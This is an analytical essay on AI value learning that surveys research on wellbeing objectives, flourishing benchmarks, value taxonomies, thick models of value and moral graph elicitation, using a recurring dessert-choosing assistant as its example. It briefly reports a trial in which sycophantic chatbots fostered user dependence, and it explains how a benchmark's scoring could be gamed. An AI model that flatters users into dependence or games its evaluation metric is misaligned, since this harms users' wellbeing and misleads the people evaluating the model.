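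These results are evidence against using happiness as the only target, but weaker evidence against using wellbeing more broadly, since VanderWeele's domains include purpose and relationships. But some preferences seem to concern things outside his list. In a pilot question about when to be born, more people chose 1990 despite expecting to be happier if born in 1950 than chose 1950 despite expecting to be happier if born in 1990. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports that even very well-informed people don't always put happiness first.

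Expected happiness may be a good guide for a kitchen assistant, because choosing a dessert is more like choosing between an apple and an orange than like choosing a career. It is a worse guide to important decisions, where a mistake would do more harm.

### Machine Love

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) argues that revealed preference stops making sense once companies can engineer products to be more appealing than anything people's ancestors encountered. His examples include cheesecake and social media.

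He illustrates this with a simulation based on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter through safety, belonging and esteem to fulfilling one's potential. An agent wanders a grid and works on its lowest unmet need. Each square that can meet a need has a salience (how attractive it is) and a replenishment rate (how quickly it satisfies the need). The agent stays on a square until it has fully satisfied the need or a more basic one becomes urgent. Meanwhile, all its needs gradually return.

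In a supportive environment, the most attractive squares also satisfy needs fastest. In an adversarial one, Lehman adds squares that look like excellent sources of belonging but satisfy the need slowly. Suppose an ordinary square satisfies it in 2 steps and an engineered one takes 20, and that hunger returns every 10 steps. The agent spends 10 steps on the engineered square, leaves to eat with its need for belonging half satisfied, and may then go back because it remembers that square as the most attractive. It may never reach its need for esteem. A company that measured engagement by time spent would record five times as much on the engineered square as on the ordinary one.

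Like the scrolling model, the simulation shows how engagement and wellbeing can diverge. It can't show that Maslow was right about people, because his theory is built into the agent. Lehman acknowledges this and uses the hierarchy only as an example of a richer model than revealed preference.

He proposes that machines should give people unconditional support to pursue their own growth. He calls this "machine love", but the machine doesn't have to feel or imitate affection. He takes four principles from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm: care for the other person, readiness to respond to her, respect for her autonomy and aspirations, and growing knowledge of her. A kitchen assistant that followed them might learn that the woman eats cake when she is lonely and suggest calling a friend, but accept her answer if she said she just wanted cake.

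Lehman would train recommenders and chatbots to act this way by using the psychological knowledge already in language models. He deliberately avoids reducing flourishing to a single metric, which would be a crude target. But someone still has to decide whether a reply was supportive or intrusive, and people with different ideas of growth may disagree.

### Positive Alignment

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen et al., May 2026) calls for developers to train AI for human flourishing in addition to safety, in ways that users and communities direct themselves. It compares current AI safety to psychology before the field began to study wellbeing as well as illness. A model can avoid every prohibited output and still flatter people or leave them dependent on it. The team includes researchers at Oxford, Imperial College London, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

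They suggest changes at almost every stage of training. Developers would add text from many cultures that shows good relationships and careful moral reasoning. They would also train on conversations that last for months, so that a model can learn when to resist a passing wish that conflicts with the user's stated goals. A model's memory would give long-term projects priority over impulsive requests. The woman's assistant would remember that she wants to sleep better and mention it when she asks for cake.

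To measure success, they would follow users over time and record changes in mood, loneliness, autonomy, skill and resilience. Because this takes long, they also propose signs that can be measured sooner, based on self-determination theory, such as whether a conversation increases someone's sense of autonomy, competence or relatedness. Another sign is whether a person who gets help with a task can later do it alone. By this standard, teaching the woman to bake apples would be better than ordering baked apples for her every evening, provided she wanted to learn.

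The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment of its own, but developers have already adopted some similar ideas. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, OpenAI added instructions to "love humanity, be curious, be warm" to its Model Spec in December 2025, and Anthropic published a constitution of about eighty pages for its Claude models in January 2026. They say the constitution relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions and addresses helpfulness and good character as well as safety. They consider both documents rich in positive alignment, but say developers still need to add specific goals for flourishing and decide which parts of wellbeing a model should support. Some of the paper's authors work for the two companies, so this assessment is not independent.

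### Putting flourishing into the objective

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further towards a formula. Their August 2026 paper divides flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. It combines survey answers with other records, such as sickness absence, volunteering and air quality. An AI system's objective would then be:

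R = α × Π + β × F

Here Π is a conventional goal such as profit or engagement, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. Suppose the company earns 4 when the kitchen assistant serves cake and 1 when it serves fruit. Cake is worth −2 to the woman's flourishing and fruit is worth 0. If the weights add up to 1, the assistant serves cake whenever β is below 0.6. As with liking, wanting and approval, the result depends on the scales. If the company records its profit in units half as large, the threshold rises to 0.75.

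They also define a return on flourishing, the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

return on flourishing = change in F / cost

In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This might count as a success in a conventional assessment. Their rules would require the company to redesign the jobs even if the total return were positive. Under these rules, no important dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and the result must hold up under other reasonable weights and do at least as well as feasible alternatives.

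These safeguards are more convincing than the objective. Ruan and colleagues propose making flourishing part of what AI systems optimise, but they say their framework is not a ready-made reward function and should not operate as an autonomous one. They haven't calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a trial. For now, it is better suited to helping people decide whether to introduce an AI system than to guiding the system's behaviour.

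### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Developers can already test models against one version of flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,229 questions covering VanderWeele's six domains and a seventh, faith and spirituality. More than three quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and moral judgement. The rest ask for advice in realistic situations.

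Other language models judge the advice, each playing an expert in one domain. They answer yes-or-no questions such as whether the reply is actionable, and a weighted sum of their answers gives a score from 0 to 100. If a reply touches on another domain, that domain's judge scores it too, so a reply about pensions that mentions talking to one's family also receives a relationships score.

Each domain's score is the geometric mean of the scores for correct answers, advice within the domain, and advice from outside the domain that touches on it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven domain scores, so a low score in any one domain lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Hilliard and colleagues set the threshold for strong alignment at 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

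None of the 28 models they tested reached it. OpenAI's o3 did best with 72, the average was 60, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 44. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures don't show how current models would score.

The faith domain lowers the scores considerably. The average model scored 35 on faith and 81 on finances. o3 scored 43 on faith, and without that domain its overall score would have been 78. It answered 74% of the factual questions about religion correctly, so its low score came from how the judges rated its advice. VanderWeele treats religious community as one route to flourishing rather than a component of it. The researchers added the domain partly because of work by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

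The character scores are harder to interpret. Their factual part uses moral questions from a four-option multiple-choice test, so guessing should score about 25%. Eleven of the 28 models scored below that, and GPT-4o mini scored 6%, although the judges gave its advice on character a score of 85. A lack of moral knowledge would not by itself push a score that far below chance, so the low scores probably reflect something about the format or the marking.

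GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges, so OpenAI's models may have had an advantage. A reply that avoids the question gets the same minimum score as a harmful one. This scoring could penalise a model for asking the woman what she wants before advising her, though supporters of user-directed flourishing would often want it to ask.

Most importantly, the benchmark rates a model's answers and doesn't measure users' wellbeing. Someone could get excellent advice about friendship from a chatbot every evening and see her friends less because she spends that time chatting with it. Studies of users are still rare. Ruan and colleagues describe a trial by Ibrahim and co-authors that assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People given the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with socialising in person and were more likely to return to the chatbot. Another trial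 compared ways of talking to a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without one, so it couldn't show whether using a chatbot was better than not using one.

### Who sets the goal?

An assistant that pursues a person's wellbeing risks paternalism. A company could also disguise its own interests as concern for its users, or impose one idea of the good life on millions of people.

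Laukkonen and colleagues reply that users should set the goal themselves. One person might want a system that just follows instructions, while another might want one that holds her to her long-term plans. If the woman asks the assistant in the morning to help her eat less cake, it serves her own goal by suggesting fruit that evening.

This answers much of the everyday worry about paternalism, but she may change her mind after dinner. If she can cancel the goal at any moment, she may cancel it on exactly the evenings when she would have eaten cake anyway. If cancelling takes effect only the next day, her morning self decides for her evening self. She could choose the delay herself, but choosing it at breakfast would also favour her morning self.

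She might also set a goal that is bad for her, such as a dangerously strict diet. An assistant that helped her follow it would serve her stated preference but not her wellbeing, and one that refused would override her. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist what a user wants, but leave the question open.

Letting users set the goal therefore largely replaces wellbeing with approval as the target. Research on wellbeing could still help the assistant warn the woman that late sugar may be spoiling her sleep, or notice that her diet has made her miserable without making her healthier. Except in emergencies, the research would inform her judgement rather than replace it. But most people will probably never write down a goal, so the developer has to choose a default for them.

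### Whose idea of a good life?

Measures of wellbeing can favour the culture that produced them. A questionnaire about autonomy may work better for someone who wants independence than for someone who finds meaning in family duty. *Positive Alignment* accepts that no position is neutral and that even widely shared values mean different things in different places.

Ruan and colleagues cite the Global Flourishing Study, which is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries, as evidence that nearly everyone values VanderWeele's domains. This is only a partial reply, because people who agree on the domains can still weight them differently. Suppose that eating cake at her grandmother's table adds 3 points to the woman's relationships and takes 2 from her health. She should eat it if the two domains count equally (3 − 2 = 1), but refuse if health counts double (3 − 4 = −1). In some families,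 refusing would also be an insult, which would make the benefit to her relationships from eating the cake larger than 3.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let communities adapt models to their own values and have many institutions oversee them instead of one. In an experiment they describe, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for a model, which then showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard tests. Local control is fairer than a single worldwide default, but people within a community also disagree, so giving authority to communities can conflict with giving it to users. If a religious community uses its model to teach that a good daughter obeys her parents, a daughter who wants to leave needs access to a different model.

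### Slow results and corrupted measures

Even with an agreed measure, an assistant may not be able to tell whether it is helping. Suppose that serving fruit instead of cake raises the woman's life satisfaction by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, and that her daily answers vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of about 1 point. By a common rule of thumb, the assistant would need 16 × (1/0.05)² = 6,400 answers for each dessert to have a fair chance of detecting the difference. At one answer a day, collecting all 12,800 would take about 35 years.

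A company with a million users could detect the average effect within days, but the average might not apply to her. Asking about her sense of autonomy after each conversation would give faster feedback, as *Positive Alignment* suggests. That helps only if short-term changes in her sense of autonomy predict how her life goes later, and establishing this requires the slow studies that the quick measure is supposed to replace.

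Optimising a measure can also make it less accurate. *Income, personality, and subjective financial well-being* notes that passing moods and whatever a person is focusing on can affect ratings of wellbeing. An assistant rewarded for high ratings could learn to ask the woman how her life is going just after good news. Ruan and colleagues would add records to surveys, but these have similar weaknesses. They note that sickness absence can rise because health is getting worse or because people have better access to support. A company that trained a system to reduce absence might get employees who come to work ill.

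Using several dimensions makes it harder to succeed by improving one and neglecting the rest, but each dimension still needs an accurate measure. The benchmark's scoring has a loophole because it averages each dimension only over the replies that touch on it. Suppose ten of a model's replies about money also touch on relationships, and the judges score them 70 on average for how they handle relationships. If an eleventh reply briefly suggests talking to a sister and scores 40, the average falls to 67. Leaving the sister out would have kept it at 70, so training for the highest score could produce a model that mentions other people less often.

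## Must a value learner represent values by name and by reason?

A wellbeing score can show that the woman benefited from an evening with her sister, but not what she valued about it, and a ranking of desserts leaves out even more. Some researchers therefore want a value learner to represent values explicitly. It could record them by name, as psychologists do when they measure how much someone values security or tradition, or by the reasons a person gives. The woman's reason for wanting fruit, for example, might help an assistant decide what to do when there is none in the house.

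### Lists of basic values

Psychologists have measured values by name for decades. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In one common questionnaire, people read short descriptions of a person's goals and rate how much that person is like them. Some people give everything a high rating, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating and look only at which values that person ranks above others. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values fit together and opposite ones, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict.

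Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt developed with other psychologists, covers only moral concerns. Its best-known version has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People who take its questionnaire rate how much certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered or betrayed a group, matter when they judge right and wrong. They also rate how far they agree with various moral statements.

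Scores on these questionnaires correlate with behaviour more strongly for some values than for others. People who value tradition tend to follow customs, whereas the link between valuing benevolence and acting kindly is weaker, perhaps because nearly everyone is under pressure to be kind. Moral foundations are best known for predicting political attitudes. Neither list helps much with her choice of dessert, since cake could count as hedonism, or as tradition if it is her grandmother's recipe, and fruit could count as security (for her health) or conformity (for her self-discipline).

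*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used Schwartz's values to train a model that predicts which of two Reddit comments a community will prefer. First, a large language model rewrote comments to express more or less of one attribute at a time. The 19 attributes were Schwartz's ten values and nine features of style, such as humour and politeness. Small models then learned from pairs of these comments to recognise which one had more of the attribute, using the same choice rule as RLHF. Finally, the main model combined the attributes with the comment itself and learned how much weight to give each attribute in each context.

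The finished model predicted which of two comments had more net upvotes 84.9% of the time across 45 communities, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because GPT-4o had only a prompt, while the model trained on up to 100,000 pairs of comments from each community. Removing the attributes from the model gives a fairer comparison.

| Attributes included | Average of 45 communities | r/humor | r/Conservative |
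|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 87.3% | 74.5% |
| Nine features of style | 84.5% | 91.8% | 75.4% |
| Schwartz's ten values | 84.4% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| All 19 | 84.9% | 91.4% | 75.4% |

Schwartz's values added 0.7 percentage points, slightly less than style did. On comments from a later month, the full model's accuracy fell to 69.3%, compared with 68.0% without attributes. The weights are easy to interpret. For example, length has a large weight on a forum for historians, as does sarcasm on one about malicious compliance. But nobody checked the attributes directly against human ratings, so "benevolence" here means whatever the large language model labeled as benevolence. Upvotes are also a crowd's revealed preferences, and a community can upvote a cruel joke that few of its members would defend.

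### Values that differ in kind

In *The heterogeneity of human value types* (2022), Geoffrey Miller argues that one person's values differ in kind as well as in content. He complains that utility theory has no fundamental distinction between a preference for a flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against pork. He lists 30 subfields of psychology that study different kinds of value, from food psychology to the psychology of religion.

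Miller gives several reasons why a value learner should distinguish between kinds of value. People trade hotel preferences against price but may refuse to break a wedding vow for anything. They are usually honest about whether they prefer an aisle seat, and less honest about politics. Some tastes settle in childhood while others keep changing. A person's religion may predict what she eats but not which films she likes. Kinds of value also differ in how heritable they are and in how they spread through a culture.

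Suppose three people always refuse jelly made with pork gelatine, each for a different reason. Their choices so far are identical, but their reasons lead to different choices about new desserts.

| Reason for refusing | The same jelly made with seaweed | The same jelly made with halal beef gelatine |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the texture | Refuses | Refuses |
| Is allergic to gelatine | Accepts | Refuses |
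| Follows Muslim dietary rules | Accepts | Accepts |

An assistant that knew only "refuses jelly" would have to guess, and a wrong guess about the allergy could be dangerous.

A learner might discover these categories without help, however. Miller accepts that a superintelligent system trained on every book, video, purchase and sermon could in principle extract all the kinds of human value. It might do this better than psychologists, who have seen only small slices of human behaviour. He worries that people couldn't tell whether its model was accurate, but hand-written categories have the same problem, because psychologists may have divided values up wrongly. A label such as "religious taboo" is also useless unless it changes what the system infers or does. Miller's argument therefore supports testing a system on each kind of value more than it supports programming the kinds in. A system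 that has learned someone's taste in films may still misjudge her religious values, and a developer who has no list of the kinds may never check for this.

### What a preference leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, makes a more general objection. A preference only ranks one option above another. Philosophers call such a concept "thin" because it conveys that something is better but not in what way. Health, beauty and humour are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from values like these, so a learner that stores only the preferences will struggle to extend them to new options in ways people would endorse.

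A designer could try to repair this by scoring each dessert for health, beauty and so on, then adding up the scores. But some values are hard to reduce to a feature of the option. Whether serving fruit is helpful depends on what the woman is trying to do, and changes if her sister is on the way with birthday candles. Ordinary reward functions also add up scores for separate moments, so they can't easily represent keeping a promise, which depends on what she said last week.

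Adding up the scores also assumes that any two values can be traded off at some rate. Values with no such rate are incommensurable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a prosperous country without political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

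We can tell a gap from a tie by improving one option slightly. Suppose the woman chooses equally often between a slice of cake at her grandmother's table and an evening of keeping to her diet. The choice rule treats this as a tie, so if her grandmother adds cream worth 0.5 to the woman, the rule with β = 1 predicts that she will choose the cake 62% of the time. But if she is torn between family and health, the cream may make no difference, because the quality of the cake was not what held her back. A learner that stored a single number for each option could not represent this second case.

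As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages:

1. Evaluate: the person judges each option separately by each value that applies.
2. Commensurate: she weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, in a way that depends on the context, and leaves some options unranked.
3. Decide: she acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

The second stage can account for the exception that the woman might make on her birthday. But a learner using this model must infer more from the same behaviour. If she eats cake on a Tuesday, she may have judged it healthier than it is, given health little weight, or decided against cake and eaten it anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may contain too little information. They suggest taking the meanings of value words from language models, which have learned how people use those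 words, and building the meanings into a more structured model of the person.

### Standards for a role

If preferences are incomplete and change with context, they make a poor target for an assistant that helps with everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. For other tasks, they would align an AI system with normative standards that suit its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A general assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant.

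This changes what counts as a mistake. A waiter's job is to bring the woman the cake she orders, not to lecture her about sleep. A dietitian she has hired to help her eat less sugar should at least mention her plan. Both have the same evidence about her, but their roles give them different duties. A designer can therefore decide how far a kitchen assistant may push back without first discovering which dessert she really wants.

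But a good assistant still has to understand the person it assists. If she says "something nice, please", a standard that requires the assistant to be helpful and respectful doesn't determine which dessert to make. The role limits what the assistant may do with its estimate of her values, but the assistant still needs that estimate. Negotiation also has drawbacks, and is better suited to setting a standard for all kitchen assistants than to settling the many small questions that come up in one kitchen.

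### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism from AI systems to the institutions around them. A user may want meaningful connection, but a recommender system records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what she wanted. Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time, and they think this requires a better way to represent them.

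They reject bare preferences on two main grounds. First, choices mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, so someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of her father. Second, preferences leave out reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, a preference model records only a difference in taste, although each side could give arguments that the other might answer.

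Like other critics of preference purification, Edelman and colleagues point out that preferences can't settle what counts as full information or as addiction. They add that even asking about preferences requires a theory of value, because a learner could ask for infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether the woman values company, an assistant would have to think of offering her a choice between fruit with a friend and cake alone.

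They also reject what they call "values-as-text", in which developers write values in ordinary language and rely on a language model to interpret them. Constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec are examples. The problem is that the text can contain any sentence, including slogans, goals and vague hopes. For example, the principles from a public exercise in drafting a constitution included that the AI should be fun and that it should not give advice.

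A thick model of value would have more structure. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. The model should distinguish lasting values from passing wants, represent norms and goals that people share, and include enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in new situations. In their example, an assistant with such a model would infer that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

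The case against representing values as preferences is stronger than the case against representing them as text, because a written principle can include its reasons and a capable language model can use them. The grammar is also less neutral than the comparison suggests. It has to classify love and responsibility as values and addictive scrolling as something else. Edelman and colleagues make this distinction by relying on what most people would recognise as legitimate, which is a reasonable but normative assumption. The woman's evening wish for cake could be a fleeting want or an enduring love of sweetness, and excluding it from the grammar would assume in advance that it is a fleeting want.

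Little evidence exists so far. Edelman and colleagues say that people already use thick models and that early research shows they are viable, but in their own comparison of the three approaches they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" with "few existing implementations". One of their examples is a method that three of them helped develop.

### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed that method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* It collects values from many people and arranges them in a "moral graph". They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you need one that is open, and you may also look for one where the two of you can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value,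 because it reflects something you cherish.

To make this precise, they define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to together when she chooses in some kind of situation, and that she regards as part of living well. A "values card" gives the set a title and a short summary. One word can cover several cards. For example, a person who values honesty may attend to the strength of her evidence, to how a listener could misunderstand her, or to whether her words feel true to herself.

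The process has five steps:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that someone might put to a chatbot. In the trial, the questions concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who refused to do his homework, and the weapons used in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.
2. GPT-4 interviews her about what the chatbot should consider. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects, when she last lived by it, or whom she admires for doing so.
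3. GPT-4 turns her answers into a card, which she can edit until she is satisfied. The system then merges duplicate cards.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one card to another. Participants read three stories each and say whether the person became wiser. A card is wiser if someone who chooses by it no longer needs the old one, for instance because it makes clear what mattered in the old one or balances it against another concern.
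5. If most participants agree, the graph gains an arrow from the old card to the wiser one, labelled with the context. A ranking method then finds the best card for each context.

The ranking method is PageRank, which Google developed for web pages. Each card passes part of its score along its arrows, so a card gains more from being wiser than a strong card than from being wiser than a weak one. Suppose 40 people say that card B is wiser than card A, and 12 people out of 20 say that card C is wiser than B. A simple count of votes puts B first. In standard PageRank, each card here starts with the same score, say 1, and passes on 85% of its total:

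score of A = 1

score of B = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85

score of C = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57

C wins although far fewer people voted for it. This helps if the 12 saw something the others missed. It also means one misleading story can send a whole chain of votes to the wrong card.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of cards that each beat the next. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their card had a fair place in the graph. Participants also rated the process above a version of the public drafting exercise on every relevant question.

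These figures show that people liked the process, which matters if the public is to accept the result. They are weaker evidence that the graph contains the right values. Participants had edited their own cards until they were happy, so most were bound to feel represented. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

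Two other results are ambiguous. Participants endorsed cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise, but cards vague enough to suit any question would produce the same result. They also examined whether values held by people with relevant expertise rank highly in the graph. Of the participants who had discussed abortion, 60 said they had had one or considered it. The most common card among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people took part. However, only about 13 of the 60 had written that card, and the result covers only one value in one scenario.

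Klingefjord and colleagues built the graph but left training a model for later work, so the trial can't show whether a model that used the graph would give better advice.

### A value card for dessert

If GPT-4 interviewed the woman at breakfast, she might begin with a rule, "I shouldn't eat cake." If it then asked what good the rule protects, she might talk about waking up rested. In an evening interview, she might talk about her grandmother instead. The two interviews could produce the first two cards below, and another participant might have written the third.

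| Card | Summary | What to pay attention to |
|---|---|---|
| Looking after tomorrow | Choose food that leaves me well in the morning | Desserts that let me sleep; signs that I am already full; the energy I will need the next day |
| Sweetness at the table | Keep the warmth of my grandmother's kitchen | Flavours that bring back Sundays; chances to share a dessert; time to taste it slowly |
| Treats that mean something | Keep rich desserts for moments that deserve them | Whether there is company or an occasion; whether I want the taste or just relief after a bad day; simpler ways to get that relief |

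The third card might count as wiser than the other two because it balances them. An assistant that followed it would serve cake when her sister visited, and on an ordinary Tuesday it might offer baked apples or ask about her day. The card is much more useful than knowing that cake scores 1 point higher. She could also read the card and correct it, which she could hardly do with a reward function.

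But the arrows record what most participants consider wise, and dessert is her own choice. If she read the third card and still preferred "Sweetness at the table", the majority's opinion would be a poor reason to overrule her. A moral graph makes more sense for a chatbot's general policy than for one person's food choices, where she could draw the arrows herself, though she might draw them differently at breakfast than after dinner.

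The format also deliberately excludes things that don't matter to the person for their own sake. GPT-4 checks each item on a card for this, so an urge to finish the cake because it is on the counter would not appear. The cards therefore record something close to approval, along with the reasons for it.

### Do language models pick up the value or the style?

We wouldn't need to write a card for everyone if models could work out the values behind people's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with choices that have two possible explanations. In a dessert version, a woman always picks a healthy dessert with a formal description over a rich dessert with a chatty one. The model then has to predict her choice between a healthy dessert with a chatty description and a rich one with a formal description. A model that predicts the healthy dessert has generalised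 the value, while one that predicts the rich dessert has generalised the style.

The values were five of Schwartz's and six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and not harming others. The styles were 20 pairs that human raters had mostly judged shallow, such as formal or informal address. The choices concerned AI agents in eight areas, including healthcare and finance. Nine models received up to 40 examples of a user's choices before each question, and together gave about 105,000 usable answers.

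On average, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the style. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%. Results varied by value, with tradition highest at 51%.

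The examples fit both explanations perfectly, so, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, no number of such examples could show which one is right. The test therefore shows which explanation the models default to when both fit, not whether they were wrong about the users. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and their three validation experiments didn't ask people to do the models' task, so we don't know whether people would score much higher. The default still matters, because someone who has consistently chosen doctors who explain things well, all of whom happened to be family doctors, would not want an assistant to rule out every specialist.

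The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so current models may do better. In one of the validation experiments, people who had learned which value a user put first predicted the expected choice 91% of the time. Models were also highly accurate when Ashkinaze and colleagues gave them the validation tasks. They could apply a value once someone had named it, but they did not identify it on their own. For models like these, a card that names the woman's value would help more than another 40 evenings of data.

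### Seeing the same similarities

A learner may not need to name values if it groups things as people do. Suppose an assistant knows that the woman rates cake 2 and fruit 8 for how well they suit her, and must predict her rating for baked apples. If it treats baked apples as mostly like fruit, giving fruit a weight of 0.8 and cake 0.2, it predicts 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. If it groups desserts by whether they come out of an oven, the weights are reversed and it predicts 3.2. The assistant has the same ratings in both cases, but only one of the groupings matches hers.

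Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea on 50 short descriptions of actions. Americans rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty. People and language models also judged how similar the actions were. A simple learning program used one model's similarity judgements to learn the ratings. It chose among 25 of the actions, received a score for each choice, and then had to choose among the other 25.

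Programs with more human-like similarity judgements generally chose better among the new actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality and 0.61 for integrity, but only 0.23 for how enjoyable an action was. For difficulty, human-like judgements gave no significant benefit. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person. If they are right, it may also be hard to learn individual tastes this way.

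A control program judged two actions similar if their descriptions were about equally long. When it had to learn morality, it chose badly about 594 times in 1,000, compared with 38 times for a program that used human similarity judgements. When it had to learn the length of the descriptions, it did better than the program that used human judgements. Human-like representations therefore help with learning human values in particular and are not better for every task.

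Wynn and colleagues also argue that such representations make learning safer, because the program should make fewer harmful choices while it learns. Their evidence is mixed. Programs with more human-like judgements earned higher average scores during learning, but for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty they made slightly more bad choices on the main measure. When nine chatbots played the same game directly, they made almost no bad choices, and the correlation between their human-likeness and their scores was only 0.1. The fifty actions, all from one category of an ethics dataset, may have been too easy for them.

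### Psychology or a replacement for it?

These proposals differ in how much psychology they contain. Schwartz's list describes what people report, and it could turn out to be wrong. The three-stage account of decisions is also meant to describe people. But the grammar of thick models determines what deserves to count as a value, and no experiment on human behaviour could refute it.

Values cards combine psychological and philosophical claims. The claim that the woman attends to whether a dessert will let her sleep is psychological, and a researcher could test it by checking whether she chooses differently when she learns how much sugar is in the fruit salad. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants whether the cards expressed what they cared about, which tests whether people recognize their values in the cards rather than whether the cards predict their choices. The claim that only criteria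 she cherishes for their own sake count as values is philosophical.

Some psychologists think that people mostly produce reasons afterwards to justify what they have done, so the reasons they give may not be what moves them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons are still useful for value learning, because the aim is to find a justified basis for action, whether or not it caused the behaviour. On this view, the woman uses her card to state what she is prepared to stand by, and it need not explain any of her 73 evenings of cake.

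An assistant would still need to explain those evenings. If she wrote "Looking after tomorrow" and ate cake the same night, the card alone wouldn't show whether she had been impatient, had responded to the cake on the counter, or had written the card to please the interviewer. A thick model can replace the reward function, but the assistant still needs a planner, a model of how her values, urges and errors produce what she says and does. Without one, it can't tell when a card is out of date. Even an accurate card records her reasons as she sees them, including any that she absorbed from her family's contempt and has never questioned.

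## Can obligations be derived from psychology?

A value card can record that the woman cherishes her grandmother's kitchen, but it doesn't settle whether she may eat the last slice of cake after promising it to her sister. She wants the slice, and tonight she would enjoy it without losing any sleep, so eating it would be good for her. Her promise still seems to count against eating it, and the kitchen assistant can't find out how much by studying her appetite.

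What she values, what is good for her, and what she and her sister owe each other are three questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. Even if a learner had a perfect model of the man who wants his neighbours to give up their sex life, nobody would owe that man their cooperation.

Common training methods don't separate these questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. If one rater rejects a chatbot's reply because it is dull and another rejects one because it would help someone cheat a widow, the reward model receives both as rejections, without the reasons. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) separates values from moral judgements and from norms that a society enforces, and finds that researchers often leave such concepts unspecified.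 But even a rater's moral judgement is only evidence of what she believes people owe each other, and that belief may be wrong.

The question of what people owe each other matters more as a system affects more people. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, accept that there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant that can significantly affect only its owner with her preferences. But they don't think a system that could shape humanity's future should depend on any one person's preferences.

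### Hume's gap and Moore's question

*Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, ends with a complaint about other moral philosophers. They begin with statements about what is the case and move to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. We can put the argument as follows:

1. Descriptions of what people want, feel and do contain no "ought".
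2. A valid argument can't have anything in its conclusion that its premises lack.
3. Therefore, no such descriptions validly imply that anyone ought to do anything.

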